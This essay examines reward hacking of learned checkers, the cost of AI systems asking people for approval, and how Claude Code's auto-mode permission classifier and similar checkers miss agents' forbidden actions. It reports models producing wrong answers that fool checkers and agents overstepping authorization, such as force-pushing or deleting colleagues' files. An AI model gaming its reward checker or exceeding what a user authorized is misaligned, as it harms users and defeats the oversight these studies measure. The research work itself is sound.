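| Rules, then an ordinary small model | 57.3 | No |
| Rules, then the specially trained version | 55.6 | Yes |

Before it was used to train a model, the specially trained checker did better than the ordinary version on a fixed set of answers. It recognized 62 percent of the correct answers that the rules had missed, compared with 49 percent for the ordinary version, and the answers it accepted were more often correct. But the model in training learned to produce wrong answers that the checker accepted, and most of the benefit disappeared. Accuracy on the fixed set was therefore a poor guide to how well the checker would work when a model was being trained to satisfy it.

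Huang and colleagues also found that inputs as simple as empty characters or garbled text fooled checkers that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Checkers that give a verdict directly were much harder to fool, and training with one of them produced no hacking. So a checker's design matters, as well as whether it is learned. The experiments used only small models and mostly math problems with short answers.

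In this comparison, adding a learned checker could improve performance, while the written rules were harder to cheat. This doesn't show that written rewards are generally safer, because the software tests were also written by hand, and they fail in the opposite way. When the math rules are wrong, they usually reject good answers, which wastes some training but gives the model nothing to exploit. A software test checks only the cases its author thought of, so it can accept a bad program, and a model that finds such a program gets a reward every time it uses the trick.

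*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* describes seven checkers, each deliberately given one fault of a kind that developers introduce in practice, such as using an outdated policy or a language model as the judge. The dangerous checkers are the optimistic ones, which score some behavior too generously. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues likewise found that overly generous scores account for most known examples of reward hacking, so their method is biased toward lowering scores. For safety, it may matter less whether a person or a machine wrote the scoring rule than whether the rule's mistakes give the AI credit it hasn't earned.

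Ruth's assistant can't make much use of the strict kind of check. A program can confirm that the contractor has an hour on Tuesday and that no client meeting has moved, but not that she would rather have kept the lunch. *What Broke & Why* advises developers to make tasks checkable when possible, but accepts that open-ended helpfulness mostly isn't checkable and that learned rewards are worth their drawbacks there. For those parts of the job, the assistant can either rely on a learned judgment of what Ruth wants or ask her.

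## What it costs to keep asking people, and what coding agents show

One question about a staff lunch costs Ruth almost nothing. But suppose her assistant reaches 400 points a day at which it would consult her, and she needs 30 seconds to read and answer each question:

400 × 30 seconds = 3 hours 20 minutes

If answering questions takes that much time, she might as well run the calendar herself. A pseudo-genie with a query rate of 1 percent would ask her four questions a day, which would take her two minutes to answer.

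Most of the "great cost" Christiano complained about on Arbital was human time of this kind, and he expected it to multiply once people need AI help with the decisions themselves. To decide whether to replace the roof, Ruth may ask another AI system to compare loans, and if that system is also a task AI, it will bring her more decisions to make. If every decision raises 10 smaller ones, three levels produce 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 questions at the bottom. Ruth would spend more than eight hours answering them to make the single decision about the roof.

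A lower query rate cuts this number by much more than its own size. Suppose the smaller decisions reach Ruth only when she is working on the larger one herself, because a predicted answer doesn't require her to consult anyone. If the systems she consults have a query rate of *q*, the expected number of decisions she handles, including the one at the top, is

1 + 10*q* + (10*q*)² + (10*q*)³

| Query rate | Decisions Ruth handles | Her time |
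|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,111 | over 9 hours |
| 50% | 156 | 78 minutes |
| 10% | 4 | 2 minutes |
| 1% | 1.1 | 33 seconds |

If the AI asks Ruth about fewer than 10 percent of decisions, each one she handles leads to less than one more on average, so extra levels barely matter. An AI could ask about one decision in twenty and still avoid the explosion. But its predictions get harder, because it has to work out what Ruth would have concluded after hours of consultation that never took place.

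An agent that stops to ask a question can also sit idle for hours until someone answers. For *Running auto mode in production*, an article for Anthropic about its customers, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who had started an AI agent on a programming job at 10 p.m. It worked until 5 a.m. and had three proposed changes ready for him when it finished. If it had stopped at 10:05 to ask a 30-second question, the work would have waited until morning.

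### Slow may be enough for one job

The usual reply is that an AI doesn't need to handle everyone's calendar to be worth building. Yudkowsky argues on Arbital that a task AI might still be powerful enough for "pivotal acts", a few actions that would greatly improve humanity's long-term prospects. A job like that would justify answering a lot of questions. Answering 100,000 questions at 30 seconds each would take about 833 hours, which is far too much for Ruth, but a team of 21 could do it in a working week.

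Yudkowsky pointed out in *Limited AGI* that a task AI needs no more power than its job requires, so its designers could avoid running a dangerous search rather than having to make sure that the search returns a safe answer. One obstacle he listed is that more power and intelligence help with almost any goal, so there are many different places where designers would have to stop the AI from acquiring them.

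In an online discussion with Christiano, Wei Dai argued that act-based agents would probably be seriously weak in at least one important area because they depend on people and lack full autonomy. Even if they were safe, he wasn't optimistic that their side would win the competition in the long run. He was criticizing agents that predict most of what people want, so a task AI that stops to ask would be at a greater disadvantage.

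Christiano agreed that an agent that merely imitates people would be at a disadvantage by default, but he didn't see why an approval-directed one would be. He hoped developers could collect the human judgments in advance, so the agent wouldn't need any while it worked. He wasn't sure this was possible, or that it was necessary if everyone could accept an oversight overhead of less than 1 percent.

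The pivotal-act reply and Dai's worry are compatible. A slow, careful AI is enough if it finishes its one job before a faster rival matters, or if the job itself ends the race. It isn't enough for a company whose assistant has to compete with one that never interrupts. Companies that sell coding agents are already in this position.

### A classifier in place of the person

A coding agent is an AI that reads, writes and runs software for its user. Anthropic's Claude Code is one of the most widely used. In manual mode, it asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. In auto mode, a second AI model approves or refuses most of these actions. Auto mode is the closest thing in everyday use to a pseudo-genie, because the agent works as before but a model's judgment replaces most of the user's chances to step in.

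Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the original design, from early 2026:

1. Actions that only read information go ahead. So do edits to files inside the user's project, since the user can review those later.
2. Nearly everything else goes to a classifier, which sees the user's messages and the agent's actions. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into anything, and it doesn't see the results of earlier actions.
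3. The classifier first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt.
4. If the quick answer is to block, the classifier reasons through the case at length and decides again.
5. A blocked action goes back to the agent with a reason, and the agent looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the product turns to the user.

The hard part is deciding what the user has authorized. The classifier has to interpret an order much as the act-based AI in Arbital's pink-cars example would, but Anthropic instructs it to be strict. Anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorized until the user says otherwise, and a question such as "can we fix this?" doesn't count as an order. Under rules like these, Ruth's "sort out Tuesday" wouldn't authorize canceling a client.

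Auto mode differs from Christiano's pseudo-genie in several ways, though. The user still states the task, so the machine is told its objective and fills in only the approvals along the way. The classifier also applies more than 20 rules that people wrote to block actions such as destroying data, switching off security logs and changing shared systems without review. Anthropic later added rules that block an action even when the user asks for it. A pure predictor of the user would have no such rules. Auto mode also makes more sensible use of the person's time, because it consults them after repeated trouble, while a pseudo-genie does so at random.

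### Danger recognized, consent misread

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 actions from its own employees' ordinary work and found that it wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of them. The quick answer alone would have blocked 8.5 percent. For an agent that takes 400 such actions a day, 0.4 percent means one or two needless blocks, and most of these only require the agent to retry.

The more important test used 52 "overeager" actions, in which the agent was trying to help but went further than the user had authorized. They came from real sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The classifier let 17 percent of them through, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could easily be from about 9 to 30 percent. The longer reasoning in step 4 made the classifier miss more of these actions, since the quick answer alone missed only 6.6 percent.

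In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, one user had said "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed change to a codebase), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the shared record of earlier work. In other cases, the user had approved something similar earlier in the session. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

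This is some support for Yudkowsky's view that certain things about people are much harder to learn than others. The classifier already treats deleting shared work as bad, and Christiano relied on this kind of general judgment when he expected a machine to avoid fatal orders. But the classifier misjudges how much a particular person's approval covers. Ruth's assistant could make the same mistake if she once let it move a client and it took that as permission to move any client.

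### What people do when a machine keeps asking

A miss rate of 17 percent seems high compared with a careful human reviewer's, but people who face a stream of permission requests stop reading them closely, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) includes an experiment that measured this fatigue.

A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, since only the text had changed. The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6 percent. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. In 800 cases it blocked a command that the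 tester had approved, and the reverse happened only six times.

The testers also got worse as they went on. They stopped about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate didn't change.

The setting was artificial, since the testers had no projects to lose, and a developer whose database is at stake may well read more carefully. The commands were also clearly dangerous, so the classifier didn't have to infer much about what anyone meant. And Anthropic sells the product it was testing. Even so, the gap is very large, and a fall from 17 to 5 percent within a session is hard to explain by the setting alone.

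Data from ordinary use are consistent with this picture but don't prove it. Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission requests but reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents. Most of the requests are probably for safe commands, so a careful reader would approve nearly all of them too, and people often reject a plan because they want a different one, not because it is dangerous. Still, people evidently exercise judgment when a question matters to them and doesn't come up every minute.

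Christiano's arithmetic is therefore incomplete, because it treats every answer as equally useful, however many questions came before it. Suppose one of the assistant's 400 daily actions is dangerous. If Ruth reviews all 400 and is about as alert as the testers, she will review most of them at a point when she catches only 5 percent of dangerous actions. If the assistant instead has her review four actions chosen at random, she may stay perfectly alert, but there is only a 1 percent chance that the four include the dangerous one. Neither approach gives much protection. Asking helps most when the questions are few and well chosen.

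The engineer at Nuro had started building a similar system before auto mode came out. According to Vorwerck, a small model approved routine actions, about 90 percent of them all, and sent anything sensitive to a person. For Ruth, that would mean spending 20 minutes a day answering 40 questions.

The experiment also raises a problem for the pseudo-genie idea. A machine that predicted the testers perfectly would have approved 86 percent of the dangerous commands, just as they did. Christiano's weak claim would still hold, since the machine would fail only where the testers did, but that was most of the time. Auto mode did better because it applies a stricter standard, closer to what the person would want on reflection, instead of predicting what a tired person will click. People at Anthropic wrote part of that standard by hand, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came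 from those rules and how much from the model's learned judgment.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each one and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

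Among business customers, people who use auto mode complete about 25 percent more pull requests, but this may be because keen users switched to it first. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default.

Many users had already stopped answering permission questions before auto mode became the default. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks. Nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that approves certain commands automatically, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. These people would therefore not have used a task AI that asks about everything. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backward for someone who carefully checks every action.

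Since August 14, 2026, auto mode has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a later version made it the built-in starting mode on every plan. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps, which extends this kind of approval to people who aren't programmers.

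### Rules that nobody had stated

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study from outside Anthropic, reports a very different number. It tests how auto mode copes with ambiguous orders, using a benchmark called AmPermBench. The benchmark has 128 requests for routine tasks, such as canceling old computing jobs or deleting stale files. A typical one is "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812". Others name a whole range of tickets or leave out the word "my". Each request has an answer key that lists what the agent may touch, and the forbidden items are right beside the permitted ones.

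The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them went beyond what the key allowed. Auto mode let 115 of those 142 through, or 81 percent. Overall, the agent safely completed 32.8 percent of the tasks in auto mode, only slightly more than the 29.7 percent it completed with no permission checks.

Part of the gap between 81 percent and Anthropic's 17 percent comes from the design. More than a third of the actions were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allowed without running the classifier. Such edits are easy to undo in ordinary programming, but in this benchmark some of the files controlled the jobs. Among the actions it did review, the classifier missed 64 of 91, or 70 percent, and wrongly blocked 32 percent of the permitted ones.

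The rest of the gap comes mostly from the difference in cases. Anthropic's 52 actions were ones that a person had noticed and objected to. Ji and colleagues chose cases near the edge of what the user had authorized, where a forbidden action looks much like a permitted one. They stress that the two rates aren't comparable, and that theirs doesn't estimate how often auto mode fails in normal use. Still, Anthropic's description of auto mode says it should block a very similar case, in which a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the closest name. In the benchmark's job-canceling tasks, auto mode missed about half of the forbidden actions.

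*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains why such cases are so hard. In November the researchers ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of Claude Code and two similar products, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code. The three products' permission checkers approved between 54 and 93 percent of the forbidden actions and blocked some permitted ones. They showed no statistically significant ability to tell the two apart.

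The researchers found that 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key allowed deleting only the user's own files, but the user hadn't said so. The agent proposed deleting someone else's, and the checker approved.

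A more capable checker didn't help. When the researchers repeated the test, Codex's usual checker missed 77 of its 84 forbidden actions, and a stronger model from the same company missed 82. Claude Code's misses did fall with a stronger model, but only because that model refused to give a verdict in the second stage and the product treats a refusal as a block. More facts about the files and jobs didn't help either. When Yang and colleagues tested a range of models with a common procedure, the models missed 58 percent of the forbidden actions with the basic information, 62 percent when they were also given the results of earlier commands, and 59 percent when they were also given the owner of each item.

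Adding one sentence did help. It might, for example, limit the job to test files that belong to a particular person and project. The table shows how the added sentence changed the results of each product's own checker on the same recorded actions. The first two columns of figures cover all the forbidden actions, and the last two cover permitted ones.

| Product | Misses, request as written | Misses, with the added sentence | Wrongly blocked, as written | Wrongly blocked, with the added sentence |
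|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

With the rule in place, additional facts became useful. In the common procedure, misses fell from 9 percent to 2 percent when the models could see earlier results, and to 1 percent when they also had the details of each item. Knowing that a file belongs to a colleague is a reason to leave it alone only if the user wants colleagues' files left alone.

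The agents changed even more than the checkers did. When the researchers reran all the tasks with the added sentence, none of the three agents proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs. Claude Code finished 94 percent of the tasks correctly, up from 25 percent, and Codex finished 99 percent correctly, up from 34 percent.

This is about as close as current software gets to Yudkowsky's barrels, with the missing rule corresponding to the color of the balls in the tenth barrel. A better reasoner with the same information still guesses wrong, but the person can supply the rule in a sentence that takes a few seconds. This is also evidence that asking people doesn't have to take much of their time, since eight such sentences covered all 128 tasks. That is much less work than approving every action.

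The researchers took the sentences from the answer key, whereas a real user would have to think of the rule first. Ruth may learn that the office calendar also holds her partner's appointments only after they are deleted. Yang and colleagues didn't test incomplete or mistaken rules, and they didn't measure how often an agent would have to ask to find the right ones. The key is also only one view of what a user would want, since some people who ask for a clean-up do want everything deleted.

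Some of the remaining errors look like Christiano's view of mistakes put into practice. In one run with the added sentence, Codex's checker rated 76 of the 84 forbidden actions as poorly authorized. It blocked all 46 of those it also rated high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 it rated medium-risk. In nearly all of these approvals, its stated reasons included that the action was small, limited or reversible. That is sensible if the risk estimate is right, but it means the checker can allow an agent to break even a rule the user has stated, based on a guess about how much breaking it would matter.

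### Asking and guessing

An agent could also notice the gap and ask. Researchers tested this in 2026 with five pairings of coding agent and language model, on 69 kinds of operations task. They wrote 32 versions of each request, which differed in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified the target and how much damage a mistake could do. Nobody approved individual actions, so an agent that was unsure had to stop and ask.

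The agents mostly guessed. When a request named its target exactly, 68 percent of the runs in which the agent acted were both correct and within bounds. With the vaguest targets, under 9 percent were, and three-quarters changed the wrong thing. Yet the agents acted only a little less often when the target was vague, in about 60 percent of runs compared with 71 percent.

The amount of possible damage made almost no difference. Agents acted in 65.5 percent of runs when a mistake would stay contained and 64 percent when it would affect a shared or live system. They asked more often when they couldn't tell which item the user meant, presumably because the question to ask was obvious, but higher stakes didn't consistently make them ask. This pattern doesn't suit Ruth, who can live with a wrong guess about the lunch but wants the assistant to ask before it signs a contract with the roofer.

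How often an agent asks depends heavily on how its developers built it, which suggests that the rate is largely their choice. Across the five pairings, the rate ranged from under 2 percent of runs to 45 percent. One model asked in 32 percent of runs inside one product and in 10 percent inside another. These were fairly small models, and newer ones may ask more wisely.

Another set of tests from 2026 compared products in about 7,500 runs where an agent might do more than the user wanted. In a product that asks before it continues, agents overstepped in 0.2 to 4.5 percent of runs, depending on the model, compared with 5 to 28 percent in three more permissive products. The products differ in other ways too, so asking may not explain the whole gap. Removing the user's statement of consent from otherwise identical requests raised the rate of overstepping by 12 to 17 percentage points.

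Three people who use auto mode every day let it approve the steps they can undo, but decide for themselves on steps that would be hard to take back or that somebody else would see. Vorwerck interviewed an engineer at the software company Gusto who runs most of his work in auto mode but goes back to checking each step by hand when he changes live infrastructure. He weighs the time he saves against how catastrophic a mistake could be. The Nuro engineer also switches back when Claude reviews a colleague's code on his behalf. At Garner Health, a manager set auto mode not to approve messages to other people, because he doesn't want Claude to speak for him. These are satisfied customers in a company's own publicity, so they aren't a fair sample.
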